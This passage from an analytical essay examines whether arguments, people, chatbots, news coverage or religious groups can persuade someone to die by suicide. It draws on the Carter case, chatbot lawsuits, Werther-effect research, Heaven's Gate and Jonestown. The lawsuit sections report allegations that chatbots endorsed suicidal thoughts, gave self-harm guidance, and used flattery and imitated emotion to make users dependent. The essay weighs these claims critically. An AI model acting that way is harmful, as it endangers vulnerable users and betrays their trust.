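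Part of the disagreement is about definitions. If psychiatrists treat suicidal behaviour as in itself a sign of disorder, no study could disprove the link between the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this version of the claim as a judgement about which choices are rational. It also warns that a diagnosis does not make someone incapable of deciding for themselves.

Neither side's figures show which deaths resulted from philosophical argument. People without a disorder may act with little reasoning in a sudden crisis, after a loss or while drunk, and people with depression may reason carefully from false beliefs about their future. A clear case would involve someone who was healthy, safe, free of pressure and not expecting an afterlife, and who decided to die because of the argument. No case described above meets all these conditions. That is only moderate evidence that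 such deaths are rare, because death records seldom include what a person had been reading or thinking about.

### Why people decline to act on arguments they cannot refute

Many people have read Hegesias's successors, and few could refute them on the spot. Albert Camus opened *The Myth of Sisyphus* (1942) by asking whether a life without meaning is worth living. He argued that it can be, but he also thought that people don't need an argument to keep living, because "the body's judgment is as good as the mind's" and the body shrinks from annihilation. He added that we acquire the habit of living before the habit of thinking. He also said he had never seen anyone die for the ontological argument, an abstract proof of God's existence.

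Camus's explanation relies on something close to the survival drive, but Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) explains the same kind of refusal without it. A friend of Alexander's in business had complained that job applicants lacked the basic skill of accepting a conclusion once given a valid argument for it. Alexander came to think that most people are wise to lack this skill. He had read several fringe theories of ancient history, found each one convincing, and then found the rebuttals equally convincing. If false arguments on a subject persuade someone as easily as true ones, being persuaded is no evidence that a conclusion is true, and they do better to keep their earlier opinion.

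Suppose a listener gives a drastic conclusion a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and finds true arguments convincing 90% of the time. If false arguments convince them only 1% of the time, a convincing argument should multiply the odds by 90 and raise the chance to about 8%. If false arguments convince them 60% of the time, a convincing argument should multiply the odds by only 1.5, which leaves the chance below 0.2%.

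A persuader makes matters worse by choosing which argument to present. Suppose each false argument has only a 1% chance of convincing a listener, but the persuader has 100 independent ones and knows the listener well enough to pick the best. The chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Even a fairly careful reasoner should then learn very little from being convinced, and how they should respond depends on the argument's source as well as on how good it seems.

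Goetz (2009), in *Reason as memetic immune disorder*, argues that cultures protect their members in a similar way. Every culture has dangerous ideas, but people who grow up with them learn not to follow them to their conclusions. Many Americans, for example, call the Bible the word of God but ignore its command to stone adulterers. Goetz calls such habits antibodies and says they are often highly illogical. Someone who becomes more consistent may notice and discard the protective habit but keep the dangerous idea. *Buckets and memetic immune disorders* (2017) restates the danger in logical form. If a person believes P and reasoning convinces them that P implies Q, they must now accept Q, even if P was wrong all along.

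Someone who is sure that Q is false can apply the same logic in reverse and conclude that either P is false or the step from P to Q is faulty, without knowing which. Most people treat a seemingly valid proof that 1 equals 2 this way. Goetz recommends something similar when he says that a repulsive conclusion may be a warning that one's reasoning has lost a safeguard.

Goetz's evidence is mainly anecdotal. He notes that converts are often more zealous than people raised in a religion, and suggests that converts lack the defences against its ideas that people raised in it develop. One reader replied that conversion itself takes zeal, so converts are a selected group. Repulsion is also an unreliable guide, since people have felt it towards harmless customs and true ideas. But a person who wrongly rejects an argument for their own death can reconsider it later, which is impossible after acting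 on a bad one.

### Drive or distrust?

Some of the protection against being argued into dying clearly does not require a survival drive. Alexander mentions the argument that we are probably living in a computer simulation, and says that he has never heard a coherent refutation of it or met anyone who lives by it. People can hear that argument and carry on as usual without any fear of death. Habit and a general distrust of arguments are enough, and they probably explain much of readers' indifference to philosophical arguments for dying.

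In the invented model, no survival drive, however strong, protects an agent who is certain that it will survive the act. A general distrust of arguments helps here because it keeps a clever argument from convincing the agent of this. Distrust does little against pain or a sudden impulse, since no one has offered an argument, but the dread of injury and death may still hold a person back in those cases.

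Distrust can also do harm. A person with depression may dismiss good evidence that treatment works or that other people would miss them, and Epictetus's friend nearly refused to listen to the argument that helped save him. A leader can teach followers to distrust everyone outside the group. The survival drive has an advantage over distrust because it makes arguments for dying harder to act on without interfering with arguments for living.

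To tell a survival drive from general distrust, researchers could give people arguments they cannot refute for equally unusual and burdensome conclusions, some involving a small physical risk and others only a loss of money. General distrust should produce about the same number of refusals in both groups, so extra refusals of the physically risky conclusions would point to the drive. People with amygdala damage would make a useful comparison, because S.M. could reason about danger on paper but did not hold back from it in the pet shop. If healthy people rejected the risky conclusions more often than the financial ones but these patients did not, fear would account for refusals that distrust alone does not explain.

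## One person, a chatbot or the media as the persuader

Unlike a book, a person who wants to change someone's mind can answer objections, learn what the listener is afraid of and try again the next day. In July 2014 Conrad Roy, an 18-year-old in Massachusetts, died by suicide after his girlfriend, Michelle Carter, then 17, had pressed him to do so for nearly two weeks. A judge had to decide whether her words had caused his death, and in 2017 convicted her of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced her to 15 months.

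### What the judge found in the Carter case

Carter and Roy met in 2012 and rarely saw each other afterwards, but they were in constant contact by phone. Roy had depression, and the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts recounts in *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019) that he had attempted suicide several times since October 2012, each time stopping or looking for help. Carter at first urged him to get treatment. In June 2014, when she was about to enter hospital for an eating disorder, she asked him to come too. After he refused, she began helping him plan, scolded him for delaying and played down his well-founded worry about what his death would do to his family.

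The trial judge, who sat without a jury, called this conduct reckless but found that it did not cause the death, because Roy had done much of the planning himself and caused his own actions until the last evening. That evening, Roy began an attempt, became frightened and broke it off, as he had done before. Carter told him during a phone call to go on, he did, and she called nobody. The judge reasoned that Roy had ended a chain of "self-causation" by stopping, so Carter was responsible for what followed.

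On appeal, the Supreme Judicial Court understood this finding to include coercion, "in the sense of overpowering the victim's will". This is a broader meaning of coercion than the one used in the first section, since Carter was miles away and could not have forced him to do anything. The court upheld the conviction, but it asked only whether a judge, viewing the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution, could have found causation beyond reasonable doubt.

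Roy's survival drive was working, since fear, or something like it, had interrupted several of his attempts, including the last one. If the judge was right, one instruction from a person he trusted overcame that drive within minutes, after many days of pressure had failed.

The evidence for the instruction is thin, however. Nobody recorded the call, and the main source is a message that Carter sent to a friend two months later. Her lawyers argued in the *Michelle Carter Appeal Brief* that this message did not prove she had told Roy to continue, that other evidence refuted it, and that nobody had shown he would have lived if she had called for help. The court replied that a confession needs only some independent evidence that a crime took place, and that the earlier messages and the phone records were more than enough. That settles the legal point but doesn't show what Roy would have done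 if Carter had said nothing, since a person who has stopped several times may still start again. The judge also thought it irrelevant whether Roy might have died on some later date. He was surely right for a criminal verdict, but we would need to know this to judge how much difference persuasion makes.

### Whose will was overpowered?

Binder and Chiesa (2019), in *The Puzzle of Inciting Suicide*, found no American case before Carter's in which a court had convicted someone of homicide for words alone after an intentional suicide. They trace the difficulty of such cases to two ideas of causation. Under the idea they call utilitarian, people cause any result that they could expect and that would not have happened without them. Under the one they call libertarian, a later voluntary act by someone else becomes the cause instead. Carter caused Roy's death under the utilitarian idea, but under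 the libertarian one she did so only if his final act was not really voluntary, which is why the finding about his will mattered so much.

*Telling People to Kill Themselves*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, disputes that finding. It argues that overpowering someone's will means depriving them of free will for all practical purposes, and that the evidence did not show this. Roy was an adult, his messages were lucid, and he was depressed but had not lost touch with reality. The post also raises the question of Carter's own will. She had a history of mental health problems, and a psychiatrist testified that she was deluded and believed she was helping.

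This standard is sensible for imposing a prison sentence but too strict for psychology. A lucid person under pressure can freely do something that fear would otherwise have prevented, and in that case the persuader has still caused the survival drive to fail.

Binder and Chiesa note that Carter gave up trying to talk Roy out of suicide only after he had convinced her that nothing else could relieve his misery. Carter, the persuader in this case, was therefore persuaded first, by someone whose depression was probably distorting his view of the future. When she then repeated his conclusion back to him, he may have taken it for a second opinion.

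Few such cases reach a court. Most American states punish people who assist a suicide, but only a few have laws against encouragement alone, and in 2014 Minnesota's supreme court struck down a ban on encouragement as a violation of free speech. Binder and Chiesa doubt that the behaviour is rare, given how many teenagers consider suicide and how much they communicate online. If they are right, many people have heard such encouragement and lived, and their cases are unlikely to appear in court records.

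### Lawsuits over chatbots

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*). He had been struggling with his mental health, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the federal court in Florida dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or show good cause to reopen the case. ABC 17 News reported that the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, on terms that were not immediately available. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) summarises the claims as encouragement of suicide and other psychological harm, but no jury weighed them because the cases were settled.

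The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, claiming wrongful death, negligence and a defective product, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that OpenAI had the technology to cut off conversations about self-harm, since it blocked requests for copyrighted material, and chose not to use it. OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve that day and wrote that its top priority was not to make "a hard moment worse". It denied in its November 2025 answer to the court that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said that the boy had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

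Both accounts can be partly true. A program that has given good advice many times may still do harm at a bad moment, including by influencing someone who has been suicidal for years. A jury would have to decide the same question as Carter's judge, but it would have a transcript to read.

In February 2026 a California court coordinated *Raine* with 11 other cases against OpenAI. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The cases concern GPT-4o, an older model (Tech Justice Law, *Case Update*). Five of the eight cases described in the request for coordination concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*,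 2026).

The rulings since then have been procedural. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August the judge appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, who are also suing Microsoft. In April a federal judge let another case go ahead, this one about a man who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the judge decided only that an overlapping state case was no reason to stop the federal one.

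Families and states have continued to sue chatbot companies. A Canadian mother sued OpenAI in June over her daughter's death, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). On 14 October, four months after Florida sued the company, the attorneys general of eight states filed separate but coordinated suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes their main charge as unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. A state could win on that charge without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. The states also allege that flattering answers and imitated emotion were meant to make users dependent. In a similar case against Google, a North Carolina couple allege that the Gemini chatbot on a school laptop drew their healthy 13-year-old daughter into an obsession and helped her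 plan a suicide (Law360, *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*).

### A boy with no known history

*Habib v. OpenAI*, filed on the same day as the states' suits, bears most directly on whether an argument can overcome the survival drive. It concerns a 15-year-old who was near the top of his class and had no history of mental illness. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, alleges that over about three months ChatGPT drew him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him a good life was impossible. The group also says that a police investigation found no emotional or family cause.

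The story resembles the ancient one about Hegesias, except that a transcript should exist. If a court accepted every allegation, the boy's case would come close to one the philosophical record lacks, a clear case of someone healthy, safe and free of pressure who died because of an argument.

For now, this is only one side's account in a press release. The boy could have been distressed even if he had no history of distress. Many people who die by suicide did not report suicidal thoughts when last asked, and a teenager may hide such thoughts from his parents and, afterwards, from the police. A boy who is becoming depressed may also steer a conversation towards suffering, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its user will continue on that subject. The full transcript could show who raised the subject first and whether his mood had changed before then, but not what he was thinking when he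 wasn't typing.

His age matters as well. In the French surveys, young adults went from suicidal thoughts to attempts more often than older people did. The surveys left out adolescents, so they don't show whether the risk is as high at 15. But a 15-year-old has had less time than an adult to learn that a convincing argument can be wrong, so a death at 15 would be weak evidence about how well the survival drive protects an experienced reasoner.

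### A million conversations a week

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people, the figure ABC7 Bay Area gave in *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025).

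The estimate covers people who mention suicidal plans to ChatGPT, not people whom it has persuaded. Most of them probably had the thoughts before they opened the program, since around one adult in 20 has suicidal thoughts in a year. The count for that week would be the same if ChatGPT talked every one of them out of suicide. The weekly figures can't be added up over a year, because the same person may appear in many weeks.

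The number also depends on an automated detector, and OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 users in a million really express a suicidal plan and the detector catches 900 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else, that adds about 600 people. The total is then 1,500, or 0.15%, but two in five of those flagged are false alarms, and 100 real cases are missed. OpenAI does not publish the detector's actual error rates, and it warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

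The large number of users also makes individual deaths hard to interpret. At the world suicide rate of 8.9 per 100,000, about 71,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. This is only a rough estimate, because the users are not representative of the world's population. Some of those who died would have discussed their suicidal thoughts with the chatbot. A 1% effect in either direction would mean about 700 more or 700 fewer deaths a year, and neither would be visible in a few dozen lawsuits.

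OpenAI reports that its model's answers about self-harm and suicide have improved. In more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, an automated grader rated 91% of the new GPT-5 model's answers acceptable, compared with 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared 630 answers found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o, though two experts agreed only 71% to 77% of the time in such ratings. OpenAI wrote both the test and the standard for judging the answers. More importantly, the results cover only the model's answers, and a reply that clinicians approve of may still leave the reader feeling no better.

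In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika. Thirty volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. The survey had no comparison group, and it may have missed people who stopped using Replika because it upset them. Lawsuits have the opposite bias because they include only people who came to harm.

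A better test would compare similar people who happened to use different versions of a chatbot. When a company releases a safer model in some places before others, researchers could ask users in both groups about suicidal thoughts, much as they compare suicides before and after a barrier goes up.

### News reports and whole populations

Researchers have done something like this for the news. Coverage of a celebrity's suicide reaches millions of people within a few days. Nearly all of them go on living, and death records cover the whole population. The rise in suicides that can follow is called the Werther effect, after a novel by Goethe.

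A meta-analysis of 31 studies in the BMJ in 2020 put the average rise in suicides at 13%. The studies came from Australia, North America, Europe and Asia and covered 1947 to 2016, according to the summary in *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales*. When reports described the method, suicides by the same method rose by 30%.

Worldwide, between seven and eight people in every million die by suicide in an average month, so a 13% rise lasting a month means about one extra death per million people. In a country of 50 million, that is nearly 50 deaths, which is more than enough to justify careful reporting, but it is a tiny failure rate for the survival drive. The extra deaths probably fall mostly among people who were already at risk, so the rate is higher for them. If all the extra deaths occurred among the 4.7% of adults who have had suicidal thoughts in the past year, the rate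 in that group would be roughly 1 in 50,000.

A rise in suicides after a news story could have other causes. *A Study of the Impact of Thirteen Celebrity Suicides* warns that researchers may pick only the celebrities whose deaths seemed to have the greatest effect. That would inflate the average. Grief for a loved performer might do harm even if journalists reported the death carefully. Some of the people who killed themselves might have done so a few weeks later anyway. Death records also do not show whether they had seen the reports.

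Coincidence is a less plausible explanation, because an economic slump would raise suicides by every method, not just the one reported in the news. In *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides*, Ha and Yang (2021) used daily figures from South Korea between 2005 and 2018 and found that suicides rose by 16.4% within a day of the reports. Few other causes act so quickly. The effect was larger among women, young people and people of the same gender as the celebrity. Ha and Yang studied highly publicised deaths in a country with an exceptionally high suicide rate, so the figure should not be assumed to hold for less publicised deaths or other countries.

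News stories rarely argue that anyone should die. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* suggests that readers may identify with the person in the story, come to see suicide as an accepted response to trouble, or more easily call a particular means to mind. None of these gives readers a reason they would find convincing after much thought, and when suicides rise within a day of a story, there has been little time for thought. A general distrust of arguments is therefore of little use against this kind of influence.

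Stories can also protect people. In 2010, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues named this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* whom three boys talk out of suicide. They found that suicides in Austria tended to fall after newspapers wrote about people who had suicidal thoughts and found another way to cope. That was a correlation, but in a 2022 meta-analysis of randomised trials, Niederkrotenthaler's group found that stories of hope and recovery slightly reduced suicidal thoughts in vulnerable people. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect* reviews research on both the harmful and protective effects of news and fiction. Considering them together makes sense if both act on undecided people, since someone whom a headline can push towards death may be equally open to a reason to wait.

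### Distress, isolation and repetition

In most of the individual cases, the person was already in distress. Roy had attempted suicide before he and Carter ever discussed a plan, Garcia's son was struggling, and OpenAI says the same of the boy in *Raine*. The *Habib* complaint denies any earlier distress, and the North Carolina couple call their daughter healthy, so the pattern may have exceptions. If it holds, the persuader changed a decision that was already close. In the invented model, an agent with 150 weighing against death and an expected relief of 145 refuses, but lowering the first figure or raising the second by 10 would reverse the decision. The same change would not affect the decision of an agent who expects relief of 40.

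Isolation removes people who might disagree. The Massachusetts court described Carter as Roy's closest, and perhaps only, confidant in his plans. Closed religious groups deliberately cut members off from outsiders, but nobody had to isolate Roy this way because he and Carter kept their conversations private. A chatbot conversation is also private unless the user shows it to someone. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which could equally be a result of loneliness or a cause of it.

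Repeated attempts, like a large stock of arguments, give a persuader many chances, and the listener has to resist every time. Someone who has refused many times may be better at refusing, or just less interested. But an hour of low mood matters more if the persuader is available during it, as Carter was by phone and a chatbot always is. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are harder to maintain in long conversations, and says its newer models stay over 95% reliable in tests of such conversations.

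All three features could look more important than they are, because lawyers and journalists study the people who died. Plenty of distressed, lonely people hear the same thing again and again and do not act on it. Carter's judge had years of messages from one couple, but none from couples in which the person being urged to die hung up the phone. Chatbot companies have records of conversations with people who were told much the same things and lived. A study that protected users' privacy could compare them with those who died and give the first real estimate of how often such persuasion ends in death.

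## Mass deaths in religious groups: Heaven's Gate, Jonestown and others

Researchers know roughly how many people joined and left Heaven's Gate, as well as how many died. Members of this American religious group, founded in the 1970s, expected a spacecraft to take them to heaven. In March 1997, 39 of them, including their leader, died by suicide together in a rented house near San Diego. Two sociologists had joined the group under cover in 1975, and one kept track of it until the early 1980s.

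### From bodily ascent to leaving the body

Bonnie Nettles was a nurse in Houston with an interest in astrology and the occult, and Marshall Applewhite was a music professor who had lost two university posts. They met in 1972, left the city together the next year, and decided that they were the two witnesses in the Book of Revelation, who are killed by their enemies and then rise to heaven in a cloud. *How the Millennium Comes Violently* (Wessinger, 2000) explains that they took the cloud to be a flying saucer. They taught that heaven was a physical place, the Next Level, whose inhabitants had eternal bodies without gender. Followers who overcame their human habits would grow such a body, as a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, and a saucer would pick them up alive.

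Nettles and Applewhite held 130 public meetings across the United States and Canada, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Heaven's Gate Timeline*. About 200 people came to one in Waldport, Oregon, in September 1975, and 33 of them gave up their homes and jobs to join. Robert Balch, a sociologist at the University of Montana, and his student David Taylor then posed as recruits for two months. They found little teaching or supervision, and nobody tried hard to win over doubters. After the deaths, Balch told Cornwell in an interview for Times Higher Education that people who needed persuading "obviously weren't ready to leave the planet".

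At first the two leaders promised, as proof, that enemies would kill them and they would come back to life three and a half days later. They called this off in 1976, explaining that hostile news reports had already "killed" them. Applewhite later wrote that their followers would have had every right to call them charlatans, but that nearly all accepted the new explanation.

That summer, at a camp in Wyoming, the leaders imposed a strict routine. The sociologist Janja Lalich (2004), in *Using the Bounded Choice Model as an Analytical Tool*, describes rules for the diameter of a pancake and the amount of toothpaste on a brush. Members had to report to a central post every twelve minutes and admit their lapses in group meetings. They took new names, gave up sex, newspapers and phone calls to their parents, and sometimes went for days without speaking. In the 1990s at least eight men, including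 Applewhite, had themselves castrated.

Nettles died of cancer in 1985. Balch and Taylor (2002) point out in *Making Sense of the Heaven's Gate Suicides* that this was a serious problem, because the leaders had taught that people could enter heaven only in a living body. While members believed this, suicide would have kept them out of heaven, so the doctrine protected them from it, much like the religious teachings Soper mentions that make suicide seem pointless. After Nettles died, Applewhite said that she had left her body behind and was waiting for the others, which implied that they could also reach heaven without their bodies.

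He seems to have been slow to draw that conclusion. Balch told Cornwell he was still puzzled about when the idea of suicide took hold. Wessinger reports that in 1994 Applewhite asked members what they thought about possibly having to kill their bodies, and a public poster that August mentioned the same possibility. By then Nettles had been dead for nine years, and nearly three more passed before anyone acted on the idea.

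By 1997 Applewhite was 65 and had severe heart disease, and he had told at least some followers that he thought he was dying. In 1995 the group had posted its message on the internet, received mostly ridicule, and taken this as a signal to prepare to leave. Rumours later spread that a spacecraft was following the comet Hale-Bopp, and members decided that Nettles was on board. The 39 people who died in March 1997 were aged 26 to 72, with an average age of 47.

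Wayne Cooke, a former member whose wife was among the 39, died by suicide in May 1997. Chuck Humphrey attempted suicide with him and survived. Humphrey concluded that he still had a mission to spread accurate information about the group, which he did for nine months before killing himself in February 1998. A student paper by Michael Corcoran mentions a third man, Jimmy Simpson, a former member with a history of depression who killed himself soon after news of the mass suicide broke.

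Applewhite was dead by then, and none of these men was living under the group's rules. Unlike the short crises described in earlier sections, Humphrey's intention lasted nine months, perhaps because a belief about the afterlife does not fade as an impulse does. But the men had also just lost many of the people closest to them, and the news was covering the deaths heavily. Either can raise the risk of suicide in people who hold no such belief.

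### Why members did not think they were dying

The members' decision follows fairly directly from their premises, as Wessinger and Lalich describe them. They believed that a person was really a soul from the Next Level and that the human body was a vehicle on loan. A soul could enter the Next Level only through a living representative, and Applewhite was the only one on Earth. He was about to leave, and the next representative would not come for about 2,000 years. The Earth was about to be wiped clean. The members therefore believed that they would live if they went with Applewhite and die if they stayed behind. They took all of this on the word of Applewhite and Nettles, and the spacecraft they expected did not exist.

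Heaven's Gate members believed that the body is only a vehicle, so they gave almost no credence to the idea that the act would end their existence, and their survival drive had nothing to oppose. Without that premise, their other beliefs would have given them no reason to die. But the premise gave them no reason to act on any particular day, and they had held it for years while designing websites for paying customers and watching *Star Trek*. The urgency came from their belief that Applewhite was the only way into the "Next Level", together with his failing health, since people who expect an opportunity to last another year can wait for a safer way to take it.

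Members may have followed Applewhite out of loyalty and used the doctrine only to explain themselves. Wessinger notes that they depended on him so much that they could not imagine carrying on after his death, and Lalich suggests that they may have feared being left alone more than they feared that he was wrong. The philosopher Maarten Boudry and the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse disagree about whether beliefs or bonds do more to make people die for a group. But a member who wanted to stay with Applewhite and thought that death was the end would have expected to lose him either way, so loyalty gave members a strong reason to die with him mainly because they believed they would continue to exist afterward.

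The Heaven's Gate members' farewell statements are imperfect evidence of what they believed, because they recorded them for the public, in one another's company, after 20 years of practice in suppressing doubt. But Balch and Taylor report that investigators found no sign of a struggle, and that the members had planned the deaths carefully and appeared willing. Applewhite died with them, so he probably believed what he taught.

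Nobody measured how much fear the members felt. They had spent two decades learning to ignore hunger, desire and attachment, which could have weakened the bodily part of the survival drive. One incident suggests that some of it remained. In 1995 the group bought guns, perhaps hoping to provoke an attack by the authorities, but members were uncomfortable with them and put them in storage. This shows that they did not go along with everything, though they may have objected to hurting others rather than to being hurt.

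### Joining, leaving and coming back

The group's size over the years shows how few of the people who joined were still there at the end.

| Time | Members |
|---|---|
| Peak, mid-1970s | about 200 |
| Summer 1976, on arrival in Wyoming | fewer than 100 |
| After the strict rules | about 80 |
| End of 1978 | about 48 |
| 1993 | about 25 |
| March 1997 | 39 deaths |

The early membership figures are inconsistent. Lalich writes that the group shrank by half or more when the rules came in, while Wessinger's numbers imply a loss of a fifth at most. The World Religions and Spirituality Project reports that the group lost about half its members a few months earlier, after the leaders withdrew from view and sent their followers around the country in small cells. But the group clearly lost most of its 1970s recruits within about three years.

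Of the 38 followers who died in 1997, 30 had joined in the 1970s and eight in the 1990s. Those 30 are 15% of the group's peak membership of 200, and a smaller share of everyone who ever joined. They are a much smaller share of everyone who heard the message. Nobody seems to have counted the audiences at the 130 meetings, but if they averaged only 50, then 6,500 people came and fewer than 1 in 200 of them died. Neither figure measures how well people resist an invitation to die, because the leaders were offering a way to avoid death in 1975 and did not invite anyone to die until the 1990s.

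Some people left because they had stopped believing. Dick Joslyn, who left in 1990, told reporters he had become convinced the flying saucers were not going to come. However, Wessinger found that people who left after going through the group's training usually doubted they could keep to the discipline, and mostly still believed the teachings. Some returned. The membership figures also suggest this, because about 25 members in 1993 plus eight new recruits makes 33, and 38 followers died.

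Most former Heaven's Gate members who still believed did not kill themselves in 1997, so the doctrine alone was not enough to make believers do so. It even gave some of them a reason to wait. Members taught that souls who were not yet ready would be "put on ice" and given another body when the next representative came, so a former member who felt unworthy could accept the doctrine and still see no point in dying now. Rio DiAngelo left a few weeks before the deaths, or in the final week by another account, saying that he had work to do outside, and nobody stopped him. He later discovered the bodies and continued to promote the group's ideas.

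After 1976 the leaders also asked doubters to leave and gave them money to do so. Two decades of this could make a group far more committed even if no member became more committed. In a hypothetical group of 200 people, 30 are intensely committed and 170 are less so. If 1% of the committed and 20% of the others leave each year, about 25 of the committed and four of the others remain after 17 years. The committed have then gone from 15% of the group to 86%.

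These numbers are invented, but they end with 29 members, close to the real figure for 1993. This kind of selection also removes the people most likely to object, so by the time Applewhite raised the possibility of suicide in 1994, nearly everyone who might have argued with him had been gone for years. That all 39 agreed is therefore much less surprising than it would have been for 39 people chosen at random, or even for 39 chosen at random from the 1975 recruits.

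### Brainwashing, bounded choice or conviction

Many people who heard about the deaths assumed that Applewhite had brainwashed his followers, using isolation and pressure to replace their beliefs against their will. The daily rules give this view some support. Corcoran argues that isolation from family and friends was central, and that many members openly wanted their brains washed because they hoped to rid their thinking of everything human. That wish fits the idea that the group replaced members' beliefs, but people who seek out such treatment have not been forced into it.

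The World Religions and Spirituality Project objects that only a very small proportion of people felt drawn to give up their lives for the group, and that most of those soon left. This is a good argument against the claim that the group's technique was irresistible. It is a weaker argument against the claim that the training changed those who stayed, because a treatment that fails with most people can still work on some. The proportion was also larger at Waldport, where one in six people in the room joined after a single meeting, though people who attended a meeting about leaving Earth by flying saucer were already unusually interested.

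Lalich proposes "bounded choice" as an explanation that lies between brainwashing and free choice. She identifies four elements: the emotional bond with a leader, a belief system that explains everything and offers a route to salvation, a set of explicit rules, and pressure from other members. Together these can produce a "self-sealing system", in which members interpret every event as support for their beliefs. Members still make decisions that make sense given what they believe, but they can no longer seriously imagine a life outside the group. She adds that Nettles and Applewhite usually told followers to decide for themselves, while making it obvious which decision they wanted.

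Her evidence comes from interviews with former members and the group's own documents and recordings. It explains well how the group survived repeated failures. The saucers the group expected did not come to south Texas one night in the 1970s, and Nettles apologised the next day. They did not come to a pier in Santa Monica in 1994 either. Most members stayed both times. Nettles's death should have been the greatest failure, but Applewhite turned it into a new doctrine.

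But members had more contact with life outside the group than the theory suggests. On Mother's Day in 1983, many of them unexpectedly visited their parents, stayed for about two weeks, and then returned to the group. Their parents found them pleasant and helpful. People continued to leave in the late 1980s and early 1990s, after ten or more years inside. Lalich could reply that her theory describes only the most dedicated members, but that would make it partly true by definition, because anyone who left would be counted as not dedicated enough.

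Bounded choice also does not explain why a group would die. Lalich developed the theory by comparing Heaven's Gate with the Democratic Workers Party, a radical left-wing group in California that she had belonged to. Its members also lived under intense control, but in the 1980s they expelled their leader and disbanded. A closed system may make members do whatever its doctrine requires, but whether that includes dying depends on the doctrine and the leader.

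Other scholars put more weight on conviction. In *Scaling Heaven's Gate*, Benjamin Zeller argues that the group's idea of salvation drew on assumptions about individualism and personal autonomy that are common in American religion. In his book on the group, which McKee reviewed in *Only the ways of space* (2016), he also rejects the language of brainwashing. If he is right, members believed they had each chosen a demanding path, and their training resembled that of monks. People don't usually assume that someone who takes strict religious vows has lost their will.

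Winston Davis's article *Heaven's Gate* (2000) studies the deaths as a matter of religious obedience. An essay by a scholar of new religions, published by the academic forum IAFOR, similarly examines how people who apparently were neither unintelligent nor disturbed came to comply. It contrasts Applewhite's real power over his followers with the authority of lecturers, who can set reading but often cannot get students to do it. Obedience explains the rules about toothpaste and pancakes better than it explains the members who put the guns away, or Humphrey, who killed himself nearly a year after Applewhite died.

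The people who left are the best evidence for judging these accounts. They had been through the same training, and most still believed what it had taught them, so its effect on their beliefs was strong and lasting. But they could still act against the group's wishes, which the brainwashing account fails to explain. The training's lasting effect is hard to reconcile with the conviction account if that account means that members reached their beliefs by considering the evidence freely, since nearly everything they knew about the Next Level came from two people. Bounded choice fairly describes the last 39 members, provided that two decades of departures explain some of what Lalich attributes to the system.

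### Jonestown

Peoples Temple, a church with socialist aims led by Jim Jones, had several thousand members in California in the 1970s. By November 1978 about 1,000 of them had moved to Guyana, most to Jonestown, a remote jungle settlement. On 18 November, 918 people died, including 909 at Jonestown and four Temple members in the capital, Georgetown. Temple gunmen shot the other five at an airstrip: Congressman Leo Ryan, who had come to investigate, three journalists, and Patricia Parks, who was leaving with her family.

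Unlike Applewhite, Jones treated leaving as betrayal. As early as 1973, when members defected, he threatened that the whole community would kill itself. In 1978 two trusted aides left, and one of them, Deborah Layton Blakey, warned in a sworn statement that he was planning mass suicide. That November, more than a dozen residents asked to go home with Ryan, and the killings began the same day. Unhappy members could not easily walk away from Jonestown, since the nearest town was many miles off through the jungle. The settlement therefore held many people whom a group like Heaven's Gate would have sent home years earlier.

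About 300 of the dead at Jonestown were under 18. They could not consent, and adults killed them. The children died first, which makes their parents' behaviour hard to interpret, because a mother whose child has just died and who is surrounded by armed guards is not weighing an argument about the value of life. A coroner's jury in Guyana decided in December 1978 that nearly all the deaths were murders.

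Some adults do seem to have agreed to die. A recording from that evening includes people applauding Jones and thanking him. The tape is a poor guide to how many agreed, because someone stopped and restarted it many times and frightened people had good reason to stay quiet. At least once before, Jones had let people believe they were about to die and then told them it was a test of loyalty, so some may have expected another test.

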